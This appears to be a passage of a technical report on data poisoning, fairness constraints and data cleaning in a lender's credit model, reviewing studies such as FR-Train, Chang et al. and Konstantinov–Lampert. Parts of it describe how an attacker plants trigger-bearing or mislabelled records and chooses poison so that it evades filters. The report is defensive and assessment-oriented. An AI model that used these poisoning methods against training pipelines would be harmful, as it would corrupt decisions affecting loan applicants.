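Jo and colleagues reversed 30 per cent of the Waterbirds training labels at random. POTER's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9 to 85.3 per cent, while that of a method that gives more weight to high-loss records fell from 88.3 to 52.9 per cent. When they mislabelled 60 per cent of the records in the minority groups and none elsewhere, POTER still reached 78.3 per cent. A method that corrects each label by looking at similar records fell to 7.5 per cent, because most of those similar records were mislabelled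 too.

Both teams tested their methods on random label errors, not on attacks. An attacker could plant a loan record that copies a verified applicant from group B in every detail and adds only the trigger, "marine upholstery". The record would closely resemble the reference set, so these methods would probably give it more weight. The results are good evidence that a reference set can separate rare records from badly labelled ones, but detecting a planted record with a plausible label is harder and is still an open problem.

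The approaches differ mainly in what the developer has to know:

| Approach | Group labels needed | Trusted data needed | Tested against deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | None on training records, but some for tuning | Validation set | Yes, and it helped the attacker |
| EPIc | None | None | Yes, but it deleted minority records |
| FUSE | None | 20 examples per class | Yes, by malicious participants |
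| RFC | Every training record | Clean validation set | Yes, with linear models |
| Qiao and colleagues | Reference and validation sets | Clean reference set | No, label errors only |
| POTER | Reference set | Clean reference set | No, label errors only |

### How far the image results carry over

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds chosen to mislead a model, which guarantees that its small groups are hard to learn. Group B in a loan file may be small without being hard to learn. If its members repay for the same reasons as everyone else, the model's losses on their records will be ordinary, and a filter may treat both groups alike.

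The number of planted records also affects how easily they are detected. In the main experiments they were about as rare as the smallest group. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a test on medical images in which 471 planted pictures made up 28 per cent of one class. The detector found between 466 and 471 of them in each of five runs and flagged no genuine pictures. It did so well because so many similar records form a distinct cluster, but a careful attacker would plant fewer.

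There is less evidence from other kinds of data. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran one test on pairs of sentences, using a method related to JTT. With 1 per cent poison, the attack succeeded 14.4 per cent of the time, compared with 5.3 per cent under ordinary training. The effect was in the same direction as on CelebA but far smaller. This result and Malkani's evidence from hospitals make it likely that the conflict occurs outside image benchmarks, but its size, and even which group it harms, have to be measured in each system.

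The measured loss of accuracy also depends on how the defence is tested. *TARE* (2026) varied only the amount of clean data available for removing a backdoor from an image model, and the reported loss shrank towards zero as that amount grew. Malkani found that when the largest skin centre attacked, accuracy under the ordinary robust rules fell by 7.5 to 10.4 points from losing the centre's honest images and by a further 2.3 to 3.8 points from the attack itself.

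An assessor can measure the conflict in the lender's own system without waiting for better benchmarks. The simplest check is to count the flagged records by group, which would reveal the 20 and 2.4 per cent figures. The lender can then retrain with group B's 200 flagged records restored and compare the old and new models' accuracy for that group.

If the lender uses a method such as JTT, the testers should run their trial attacks with it switched on. One attack on CelebA, with 2 per cent poison, succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time with ordinary training and 46.8 per cent of the time with JTT.

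## Fairness rules trained on poisoned data

Methods such as JTT estimate which records need extra weight. A lender that knows who belongs to group B can be more direct and train the model under a fairness constraint, which limits how differently the model may treat the groups.

### How a constraint changes the weight of a record

Constrained training minimises the usual average error, but only among models whose gap between groups is small enough:

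$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta(\theta)\le\delta$$

Here Δ is the gap on one of the fairness measures, calculated from the training records, and *δ* is the largest gap the developer accepts. A *δ* of 0.1 allows a gap of up to ten percentage points, and a *δ* of 0 allows none.

Each of the lender's 10,000 records counts equally in the average error, but the fairness gap is calculated from a separate rate for each group, so a record has more effect on a rate based on fewer records. Equal opportunity compares only creditworthy applicants, about 600 in group B and about 5,900 in group A, so one such record from group B moves its group's rate nearly ten times as far as one from group A.

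Suppose a model approves 80 per cent of creditworthy applicants in both groups. An attacker then plants 100 records in group B that show heavy debts and no steady income but carry the label "creditworthy". The model refuses all 100, so its measured approval rate for group B drops from 480 of 600 to 480 of 700, or 68.6 per cent, although it treats real applicants exactly as before. Training without a fairness constraint can leave these 100 errors in 10,000 records uncorrected, but a constraint that requires equal approval rates forces the model to close an 11-point gap that does not exist among real applicants. It could do so by refusing about 670 more good applicants from group A, or by approving people from group B who resemble the planted records and probably won't repay.

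Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give a general limit. If a share *α* of the file is planted, and creditworthy members of a group make up a share *r* of the genuine records, the attacker can move that group's measured approval rate by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha}$$

With 100 planted records, this is 14.3 points for group B and 1.7 points for group A.

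### Attacks on fair models

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, tested whether attackers can exploit this. They used 5,278 COMPAS records, with race as the group, and census records of 48,842 people (the Adult dataset), with sex as the group. The attacker worked in one of two ways:

- **Choosing records.** The attacker adds genuine records with their original labels and controls only which ones go in.
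- **Choosing labels too.** The attacker may also reverse the label of any record.

A program picked the records one at a time. At each step it took the record that would most increase a combination of the model's error and its gap between groups, then adjusted a stand-in model.

The constraint was equalised odds. One fairness method retrained the model repeatedly with changing penalties until the gap was below 10 points or 1 point. The other was the original method of Hardt and colleagues, which equalises the rates exactly by changing some of a finished model's answers. The table gives test accuracy under the most damaging attack of each kind, with planted records equal to a tenth of the clean data:

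| Largest gap allowed in training | COMPAS: no attack | Records chosen | Labels chosen too | Adult: no attack | Records chosen | Labels chosen too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 93.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 10 points | 94.0% | 80.6% | 76.3% | 94.3% | 92.3% | 85.5% |
| 1 point | 93.5% | 73.1% | 71.0% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| None (exact equality) | 87.4% | 70.8% | 68.3% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 81.1% |

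Accuracy under attack mostly fell as the constraint tightened. On COMPAS, exact equality ended with the lowest accuracy, but it also started with the lowest, and the biggest falls came with the 1-point limit. On Adult, a model that gives everyone the same answer scores about 81 per cent, so the last two figures in the right-hand column are about as bad as they could reasonably be.

The program put most of its planted records in the smallest subgroup. On COMPAS, this was the people in the smaller racial group who had that group's rarer label, about 7 per cent of the clean data. Unconstrained models got nearly all the planted records wrong, so they had largely ignored them. Models with the 1-point limit got about 20 per cent of them right, and almost 40 per cent when the attacker planted twice as many. The extra mistakes on real people were mainly in the majority group.

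The attack also undid the fairness the constraint was meant to ensure. On COMPAS, when the attacker could only choose records, models that met the 1-point limit in training had an average gap of 37 points on clean test data, compared with 21 points for an unconstrained model that was not attacked. The effect on Adult was smaller and less regular. Under exact equality, attacks of this kind raised the test gap from 3 points to between 14 and 19.

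These experiments probably overstate the effect the lender should expect. Chang and colleagues first removed the records that were hard for a model to classify, 40 per cent of COMPAS, because accuracy on the full dataset was only about 67 per cent. They then let the attacker choose from those records. The attacker knew the clean data and the constraint, and planted a share of poison about ten times the lender's. The experiments are good evidence for the direction of the effect, at least for the simple models tested (logistic regression), but not for its size in an ordinary loan file.

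### FR-Train and trusted records

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, start from an example with ten loan applicants, five men and five women. On clean data, a cut-off that equalises approval rates is right for eight of them. After an attacker reverses the labels of two men, the best equal cut-off is right for only six, while a cut-off chosen without regard to fairness is still right for nine. Their remedy is to give the training program a small set of records that the attacker has not touched:

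1. A classifier learns to predict the labels, as usual.
2. A second network tries to guess each person's group from the classifier's decision. The better it does, the larger the penalty on the classifier.
3. A third network tries to tell training records, paired with the classifier's answers, from trusted records with their own labels. If it can, the classifier is out of line with the trusted data and incurs another penalty.
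4. Training records that look like trusted ones get more weight.

The program minimises *L*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>2</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>3</sub>, where *L*<sub>1</sub> is the classifier's error and *L*<sub>2</sub> and *L*<sub>3</sub> are the two penalties. The developer sets the weights *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub>.

Roh and colleagues reversed the labels of 10 per cent of the training records, all from one sex, choosing those that would hurt accuracy most. They measured fairness by the approval ratio, the lower group's approval rate divided by the higher group's:

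| Method | COMPAS accuracy, clean → poisoned | COMPAS ratio, poisoned | Adult accuracy, clean → poisoned | Adult ratio, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 67.4% → 63.1% | 0.45 | 84.7% → 81.9% | 0.19 |
| Fairness Constraints | 68.2% → 61.2% | 0.79 | 82.6% → 80.1% | 0.74 |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 68.0% → 57.0% | 0.81 | 76.7% → 56.3% | 0.76 |
| Label Bias Correction | 67.1% → 67.1% | 0.84 | 82.5% → 79.2% | 0.76 |
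| FR-Train | 67.6% → 67.0% | 0.85 | 82.4% → 80.9% | 0.85 |

FR-Train performed well under the attack, but Label Bias Correction, which reweights records and uses no trusted data, also performed well on COMPAS. Averaged over ten runs, FR-Train's accuracy was 65.3 per cent on COMPAS and 79.6 per cent on Adult, both lower than in the table. The attack was not adapted to FR-Train's defence.

The trusted records amounted to 5 per cent of the training data. Roh and colleagues paid online workers 3 cents an answer to label them and averaged up to eleven answers per record. The workers were about as accurate as a model trained on the true labels, which was right only 65.9 per cent of the time on COMPAS. Yet replacing their labels with the true ones raised FR-Train's accuracy on COMPAS by just 0.4 points. Trusted labels therefore seem to be useful even when they contain many honest mistakes, provided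 no attacker chose them. If the workers shared a prejudice, however, the third network would push the classifier towards it.

*Adversarial Bias* (2025) presents an attack that widens group gaps while largely preserving accuracy, but leaves models with built-in fairness methods to future work. In experiments, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found a similar weakness in methods that need no group labels. *Fairis* defends collaborative training by reducing the weight of participants whose models are unusually unfair. On Taiwanese credit data, it cut the attacker's weight from 0.21 to 0.05, but the gap for honest participants stayed between 41 and 54 points under every method tested. On the Adult dataset, it gave honest participants no advantage because their models were already so unfair that the attacker's did not stand out.

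### Limits that no learning method can beat

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, asked how much of the damage a cleverer algorithm could avoid. They make three assumptions:

1. Each training record falls under the attacker's control with probability *α*, which is below one half. The attacker can replace such a record with anything.
2. The attacker knows the clean data, the population and the algorithm. The algorithm sees only the poisoned file.
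3. The algorithm has to pick one fixed yes-or-no rule from a given list.

They prove that, for some lists, every algorithm has a population and an attack that defeat it. With probability at least one half, it picks a rule that is worse than another on the list in both accuracy and fairness. If *P<sub>A</sub>* and *P<sub>B</sub>* are the groups' shares of the population, the extra error and the extra gap in approval rates are at least

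$$\min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},\;2P_AP_B\Big\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_AP_B(1-\alpha)},\;1\Big\}$$

When 1 per cent of the training data is poisoned, the extra error is about one point whether the smaller group makes up 50, 10 or 1 per cent of the population. The extra gap grows as the group shrinks, from 2 points at 50 per cent to 5.6 points at 10 per cent and 51 points at 1 per cent. A similar bound for equal opportunity depends on the share of people who are both in the smaller group and creditworthy. For the lender, that share is 6 per cent, so the extra gap is at least 8.4 points.

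More data does not help, because the proof is a version of the identical-data argument. Suppose there are two rare kinds of applicant, renters and lodgers. In one population, the renters belong to group B and repay, while the lodgers belong to group A and default. In the other population, the two are swapped. The attacker adds renters and lodgers with the opposite group and label until both populations produce the same file. The algorithm must choose from a list of only two rules, one that approves renters and one that approves lodgers. Whichever rule it tends to pick is wrong for one of the populations.

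In another version of the theorem, the algorithm chooses the most accurate rule on the list, but that rule's approval gap is still at least *α*/(2*P<sub>B</sub>*) larger than necessary. For the lender, that is 5 percentage points, and no accuracy test would reveal it.

Konstantinov and Lampert also give algorithms that match these limits up to a constant factor when data are plentiful, but the constant is not small. For the lender's numbers, one of these guarantees caps the extra gap in approval rates at 185 percentage points, which rules nothing out because the gap can't exceed 100. The lower limits don't predict the lender's result either, since they concern lists of rules and populations designed to be difficult. If a list includes the rule "approve everyone", an algorithm can always achieve perfect equality by choosing it, although it isn't a sensible lending policy.

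### Why randomised decisions help

Blum and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed rule. Their algorithm may replace a rule's answer with a yes or a no for a small random share of people in a group.

Suppose the best rule approves 60 per cent of each group, and the lender requires equal approval rates. Group B has 1,000 real people, and the attacker adds 100 fake records that the rule refuses, so the group's measured approval rate falls to 600 of 1,100, or 54.5 per cent. An algorithm that must pick a fixed rule may have to choose a much worse one if the list of candidate rules contains no similar rule with a slightly higher rate for group B. A randomised algorithm can keep the good rule and use a lottery to approve 12 per cent of the group B records it refuses. This makes the measured rates equal and changes the decisions for only 48 of the 1,000 real people.

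How much this helps depends on the fairness measure:

| Constraint | Accuracy that an attacker with share *α* can destroy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | At most proportional to *α*, as without a constraint |
| Calibration | At most proportional to *α* |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √*α* in the worst case |
| Equalised odds, predictive parity | A fixed amount in the worst case, however small *α* is |

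The results assume unlimited data, an algorithm that may use group membership, and at least one rule on the original list that is fair on the clean population. For calibration, the algorithm may also regroup its scores after the attack.

Equal opportunity is harder because the attacker can corrupt the labels that define who deserves approval. In the worst case, the smaller group's share of the population is √*α*, or 10 per cent when 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, which is the size of group B. Half of each group is creditworthy, and a perfect rule exists. The attacker adds records that look like group B's bad applicants but carry the label "creditworthy". To equalise the measured rates, the algorithm can approve group B's bad applicants, which lowers overall accuracy by 5 points, or refuse about 17 per cent of group A's good ones, which lowers it by 7.6. Mixing the two by lottery still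 lowers accuracy.

For equalised odds, the attacker copies every record in group B and reverses the label on the copy. No rule can then separate good applicants from bad ones in that group. Because equalised odds requires the same error rates in both groups, the rule can do no better in group A, where the error rises to 50 per cent. The attack takes as many planted records as the group has members, so the lender's attacker would need 1,000 rather than 100. Still, the result is consistent with the experiments by Chang and colleagues, in which attacks on equalised odds worked even though both fairness methods randomised decisions.

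Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, shows that randomising also helps when there is no fairness constraint. It halves the error that an attacker can force, which is otherwise *α*/(1 − *α*). If an attacker has made the labels for one common kind of applicant look like coin tosses, a fixed rule must give all those applicants the same decision and may be wrong every time, whereas a rule that decides at random is wrong half the time. Blanc also proves that the best possible learning from maliciously changed labels is closely tied to multiaccuracy, a fairness property that requires predictions to be right on average within each of many overlapping groups. Whether fairness conflicts with robustness therefore depends on which kind of fairness a developer imposes.

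Blum and colleagues do not fully answer Konstantinov and Lampert, because they require the groups to be equal only on the poisoned data. In the lottery example, the rates match in the file, but among real applicants the model now approves 64.8 per cent of group B and 60 per cent of group A. The theorem limits the loss of accuracy and says nothing direct about fairness to real people. (It also accepts that two identical applicants may get different answers by chance, which a lender might find hard to explain to the one it refused.)

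### Reading a fairness figure from a suspect file

An assessor can work out how much planted records might have changed a reported rate. Suppose the lender's file contains 700 people from group B labelled "creditworthy", and the model approves 560 of them, or 80 per cent, the same rate as for group A. The assessor thinks that up to 100 of the 700 could be planted. If 100 are planted and the model approves them all, it approves only 460 of the 600 real applicants, or 76.7 per cent. If it refuses all 100, it approves 560 of the 600, or 93.3 per cent. So although the reported gap is zero, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 points against group B to about 13 points in its favour.

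This range is separate from sampling error, and collecting more records from the same source will not shrink it if the attacker's share stays the same. Using a test set that the attacker could not reach removes it. With 600 verified creditworthy applicants from group B, only the sampling margin of about 3 points would remain. If no such set exists, the assessor should report the rate, the range and the assumed number of planted records.

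## How data cleaning changes bias, and why the order of steps matters

A lender cleans its data even if it doesn't suspect an attack. It deletes incomplete records, fills in missing values, removes outliers and corrects labels. Any of these steps can change how the model treats group A and group B.

Suppose that, excluding the planted records, income is missing for 5 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B because the application form had no box for income earned abroad. If the lender deletes the incomplete records, it loses 445 people from group A and 200 from group B. Group B's share of the file falls from 10.1 to 8.6 per cent, and the model learns little about applicants with foreign earnings.

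Filling the gaps with an average keeps everyone in the file but adds false values. If recorded incomes average 40,000 in group A and 30,000 in group B, the overall average is about 39,100. The 200 people from group B with missing incomes then appear to earn about 9,000 more than their group's average. If they repay at the rate of people who earn 30,000, a model that can infer group membership may overestimate the risk of lending to group B applicants who actually earn 39,000.

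Outlier removal can go wrong in a similar way. A credit history of one year may be common among group B's recent arrivals but rare in a file that is 90% group A. If the lender treats it as an error and replaces it with the average of, say, 12 years, those recent arrivals look like established customers.

Real data show the same kind of imbalance, though it is often milder. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the Adult census records, the country of origin is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. Counts in *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes, 2019) imply that deleting every incomplete record from the training part of that dataset removes 9.2 per cent of the women and 6.5 per cent of the men. Women's share of the training records falls only from 33.1 to 32.4 per cent.

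### Deleting incomplete records or filling the gaps

In 2019, several popular fairness toolkits deleted incomplete records before measuring anything. In *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019), Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues studied how this affected the results, using the Adult dataset, 7,214 records of US defendants and 1,309 records of passengers on the Titanic. A statistical test ruled out the possibility that values were missing purely at random in any of the three datasets.

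They then compared how often each group had the better outcome, meaning a high income, no reoffending or survival. The table gives the difference between the groups in percentage points:

| Data | Groups compared | Incomplete records | Complete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | White and non-white | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Adult | Men and women | 11.2 | 19.9 |
| Defendants | White and non-white | 7.2 | 9.2 |
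| Defendants | Women and men | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Titanic | First class and other classes | 27.2 | 31.2 |
| Titanic | Women and men | 47.3 | 54.6 |

The difference was smaller among the incomplete records every time, and the researchers concluded that developers were throwing away the fairer part of their data. That conclusion depends on the measure. A smaller share of people with incomplete Adult records had high incomes, which leaves less room for a difference. According to counts from Valentim and colleagues, 31.4 per cent of men and 11.4 per cent of women with complete records had high incomes, compared with 18.9 and 6.8 per cent of those with incomplete records. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 12, but women's rate is 36 per cent of men's in both groups, so the incomplete records are no fairer when judged by the ratio, as in the 80 per cent rule.

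The effect on trained models was also modest. Decision trees trained on all the records were fairer than trees trained only on complete ones in four of the six comparisons, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The case for filling in missing values was somewhat stronger. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues replaced each one with the average or most common value, accuracy generally rose across the six kinds of model they tried. In five of the six comparisons, the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness all came from models trained on the filled-in data.

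Schelter and colleagues found that filling gaps instead of deleting records did not significantly change the ratio between groups on the Adult data. They objected to deletion on practical grounds, because a lender can delete an incomplete record from its training data but must still answer an applicant who leaves a box blank. A test that excludes such applicants does not show how the model treats them.

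### Automated cleaning in 26,400 models

The largest study of the question is by Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*. They trained 26,400 models of three common kinds on five datasets: the Adult records, newer census records from California, two sets of credit records and one of heart patients. The groups differed by sex, race or age. Earlier work had often added artificial errors, but this team worked with whatever was already in the data:

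- For missing values, they filled the gaps with an average, the most common value or a constant that marked the value as missing. They compared this with deleting incomplete records from the training data.
- For outliers, they used three detection rules and replaced the flagged numbers with a typical value.
- For labels, they ran a program that looks for label errors by confident learning, then reversed every label it flagged.

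They counted a change in fairness only if it was statistically significant across 100 models. The table shows how often each repair helped or harmed, when the groups differed by a single characteristic:

| Repair | Fairness measure | Fairer | Less fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Equal opportunity | 14.8% | 37% |
| Missing values | Predictive parity | 30.6% | 22.2% |
| Missing values | Demographic parity | 24.1% | 36.1% |
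| Outliers | Equal opportunity | 3.7% | 48.7% |
| Labels | Equal opportunity | 81% | Under 20% |
| Labels | Predictive parity | 33.3% | 47.6% |
| Labels | Demographic parity | Under 25% | Over 75% |

There is little reason to repair outliers, since doing so also lowered accuracy in nearly half the cases. Guha and colleagues suspect that the rules flagged many correct values as outliers. Filling in missing values rarely lowered accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have no reason to look for the harm to equal opportunity.

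The results for missing values changed when the researchers compared groups that differed in two characteristics, such as white men and Black women. In these comparisons, filling in missing values improved predictive parity in 51.9 per cent of cases and worsened it in 5.6 per cent. Equal opportunity improved slightly more often than it worsened. A lender could therefore report that the same cleaning step helped or harmed fairness, depending on which groups it compared.

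The choice of cleaning method also affects fairness. Of the 60 combinations of dataset, group, type of error and fairness measure tested, 53 had at least one method that did not make fairness worse, and 30 had at least one that improved it. Only 17 had a method that improved both fairness and accuracy. For gaps in categories such as occupation, filling in a constant that marks the value as missing improved fairness in 35 cases, against 18 for the alternative. This makes sense because a blank can carry information. In the Californian data, for example, occupation is blank for people under 18.

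Nobody knows the true values in these datasets, so the study cannot show whether a repair was correct. In an earlier version of the study, Guha and colleagues found 17 fields in which the share of missing values differed between groups, and in 14 of them the disadvantaged group had the larger share. They found no such pattern for outliers or labels. Those errors may be spread evenly, or the detectors may miss them in smaller groups, since wrong labels are harder to spot than missing values.

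*The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) says research on how the simpler techniques affect fairness is still limited.

### Corrections that reduce bias

Cleaning can also remove bias, and the 81 per cent figure for labels is the best large-scale evidence of this. The figure needs some care in interpretation because Guha and colleagues left the test labels as they were. The repaired models recognised good applicants more equally when measured against the recorded labels, some of which may be wrong.

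A correction is more convincing when it rests on outside evidence. For example, the lender could use bank statements to correct the records of the 50 people in group B who repaid their loans but are listed as defaulters. This would raise the share of group B labelled "creditworthy" from 55 to 60 per cent. Group A's share is about 66 per cent, so the gap between the groups would fall from about 11 percentage points to about 6. A model that approves all 50 people would also gain 50 correct answers, because the old labels counted each approval as a mistake.

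Leininger and colleagues argue more generally that accuracy and fairness can appear to conflict when developers measure both on biased data, but can rise together on corrected data. This assumes that someone knows what the correct data would look like. The 50 entries can be checked against bank statements. But an applicant whom a loan officer refused years ago has no repayment record, and reversing the label because a model predicts a different one only replaces the officer's judgement with a prediction that can't be checked either.

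Fuller records can help in the same way. If the lender asks the 200 people from group B for their missing incomes, it no longer has to delete the records of those who answer or guess their incomes. This costs more than running a program, and some people will not reply.

### Quality filters on web text

Developers of language models clean data on a far larger scale. They start with a copy of much of the public web and use automatic filters to discard most of it, including menus, spam, pornography and text in the wrong language. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines a widely used dataset produced this way, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which holds 365 million English documents from April 2019.

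One of C4's filters deleted every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents that had passed the other filters. It deleted 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English.

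The list was also a poor detector of offensive material. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31 per cent fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that a substantial minority were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships.

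The dialect figures come from a program trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, so they describe the wording of a text, not who wrote it. The word list does not explain most of the shortage of African American English, which made up 0.07 per cent of the finished corpus. Based on the deletion rates, its share would have been only about 0.11 per cent without the list. The rest of the shortage must come from the web itself, earlier filters or mistakes in identifying the dialect.

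Other filters score a document by how closely it resembles approved sources. For GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, OpenAI used a classifier that separated books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

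Each factor had a small effect. Doubling local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, as was a 14-point increase in the urban share of the population. All the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. The scores also come from a rebuilt filter, and the study did not count the articles that OpenAI deleted. It is good evidence that the filter consistently favoured wealthier and more urban areas, but not of how much text from poorer areas was removed from GPT-3's training data.

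The filter's scores had little to do with quality in the everyday sense. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues argue that any such filter reflects a choice about whose writing to prefer, so developers should state that choice and give their reasons.

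Developers of open datasets now have many more filters to choose from. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American language in training data, covers 16 of them. Some, such as the one used for the RefinedWeb dataset, only detect English. Others resemble GPT-3's classifier, and the newest use a language model to rate each text. An assessor can read a word list to see what it might delete. A language model's criteria are harder to inspect, so the assessor has to run the model on samples from different groups and compare how much of each the filter keeps.

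That comparison requires the text from before the filter. Dodge and colleagues therefore published three versions of C4: one with all the filters, one with all but the word list, and one with only non-English text removed. They recommend that all dataset makers document what they excluded as well as what they kept.

### Why bias mitigation comes after cleaning

A lender that wants both groups to count equally can give each record a weight. With 8,900 records from group A and 1,000 from group B, a weight of 8.9 on each group B record gives both groups half of the total. Suppose the lender does this first and then runs the poisoning filter from the earlier example, which removes 210 records from group A and 200 from group B. Group B's share of the total weight is now

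$$\frac{800\times 8.9}{800\times 8.9+8{,}690}=\frac{7{,}120}{15{,}810}\approx 45\%$$

The lender has to recalculate the weight as 8,690/800, or about 10.9, to bring group B's share back to 50 per cent. The 200 people are still missing, so the model has only 800 examples from which to learn about group B.

Merging duplicates has the same effect. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (Tae, Roh and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three men, one with a high income, and three women, two with high incomes. To raise the men's weighted share of high incomes to two-thirds, the high-income man needs a weight of 4. But two of the men are the same person, recorded once as Joe and once as Joseph. Once those records are merged, a weight of 2 is enough, and the old weight of 4 would raise the men's share to 80 per cent.

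For this reason their system, MLClean, sanitises and cleans the data together and mitigates bias last. Deleting or merging records can change the balance between groups, while changing the weights leaves the contents of the records alone. The researchers tested the order on census records and German credit records, to which they had added poison and duplicates. Sanitisation removed anomalies, cleaning merged duplicates, and mitigation adjusted the weights. They measured fairness by the ratio of the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, where 1 means equal rates:

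| Steps, in order | Census: accuracy | Census: ratio | Credit: accuracy | Credit: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 0.048 | 62.8% | 0.650 |
| Sanitise only | 79.1% | 0.095 | 66.7% | 0.764 |
| Clean only | 71.9% | 0.048 | 58.5% | 0.718 |
| Mitigate only | 73.1% | 0.400 | 61.4% | 1.005 |
| Mitigate, sanitise, clean | 78.6% | 0.375 | 66.2% | 0.831 |
| Sanitise, clean, mitigate | 78.0% | 0.684 | 65.7% | 0.874 |

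On the census records, moving mitigation from first to last nearly doubled the ratio and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. On the credit records, the order made little difference, and mitigation alone gave the most equal rates. MLClean matched the results in the last row but ran 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast, because it groups similar records into clusters once and uses the clusters to find both anomalies and duplicates.

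Tae and colleagues call these results preliminary. They used a simple linear model, artificial duplicates and only one attack, and they don't report how much the results could vary by chance. How the weights are calculated is a better reason to mitigate bias last than the size of the improvement in one dataset.

An exception is a filter that deletes records a model fits badly, because the weights affect that model. If the lender trains the model with extra weight on group B, the model may fit honest group B records better, and the filter may delete fewer of them. In that case, the lender could weight the data, filter them, and then calculate new weights for the final training.

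The order of sanitisation and cleaning matters as well. In the example with six people, one woman's age reads 300. MLClean treats her record as an anomaly and deletes it, although a cleaning step might have corrected the age. She was one of the two women with high incomes, so the women's share drops from two-thirds to a half, and MLClean then brings the men to a half as well. Someone should check whether an odd record has an innocent explanation before a program deletes it. (In the heart recordings described earlier, an age of 300 was a deliberate privacy code for very old patients.)

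The lender has to set its test data aside before all of these steps. If it calculates the averages for filling gaps first, information from the test records leaks into training. Schelter and colleagues found that an existing framework for comparing fairness methods handled missing values before splitting the data. Their own system calculates the averages from the training data alone and uses the same averages to fill gaps in the test data.

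An assessor can check the order of the steps from a few totals. The lender should be able to show how many records from each group remained after each step, and each group's total weight in the final training data. If the total weights are 7,120 for group B and 8,690 for group A, the lender probably calculated the weights before it ran the filter.

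## What assessment schemes and European law require

An assessor who has the lender's totals still needs a standard to judge them against. Several organisations publish schemes for this purpose, and the EU's AI Act makes some checks compulsory for high-risk systems. The Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so a European lender would have to address the three questions about training.

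### The Fraunhofer assessment catalogue

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, is one of the most detailed schemes. It is meant for both developers and outside assessors. It has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Pass marks depend on how the system is used, because a program that screens job applications needs different tests from one that checks car bodies for defects.

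The assessor first writes a profile of the application that covers its job, its setting and its structure, then works through seven steps. For fairness in the loan model, they might go like this:

1. **Protection requirements.** The assessor works out how much harm a failure could do. A wrongly refused applicant may lose a home, so the need for protection is high.
2. **Risk analysis and objectives.** Each dimension has one or more risk areas. Fairness has two, one for fairness itself and one for changes over time. The objective might be that good applicants from both groups have about the same chance of approval.
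3. **Criteria.** The objective becomes something testable, such as a gap of at most 5 percentage points.
4. **Measures.** The developer documents what it has done about the data, the AI component, the surrounding system and daily operation. Collecting more records from group B would count as a measure on data.
5. **Assessment of the risk area.** The assessor compares the evidence with the criterion. In the test on 1,000 applications the gap was 10 points with a margin of error of 12, so the lender has not shown that its model passes.
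6. **Summary of the dimension.** The assessor brings the two risk areas together.
7. **Cross-dimensional assessment.** The assessor considers all six dimensions and judges the application as a whole.

Unlike bias, data quality therefore has no dimension of its own. Data are the first heading under "measures" in each of the 13 risk areas of fairness, autonomy, transparency and reliability. This fits the idea that data quality depends on purpose, since the same file may be good enough for reliability but not for fairness. But there is no single step for checking whether the file as a whole is sound, so an assessor could come across group B's missing incomes several times, each time as a small problem.

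Poisoning has no dimension of its own either. It fits best under safety and security, although planted records can also make a model less reliable or less fair.

The catalogue leaves conflicts between dimensions to the last step. Suppose the lender's security team lists its poisoning filter as a measure, and the filter has deleted 500 records, 200 of them from group B. The security summary would show a working defence, and the fairness summary would show a model that does badly for group B. The assessor can connect the two only if someone has recorded which records the filter removed. Counting how many records each group lost to each measure at step 4 would catch the problem with less work.

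### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

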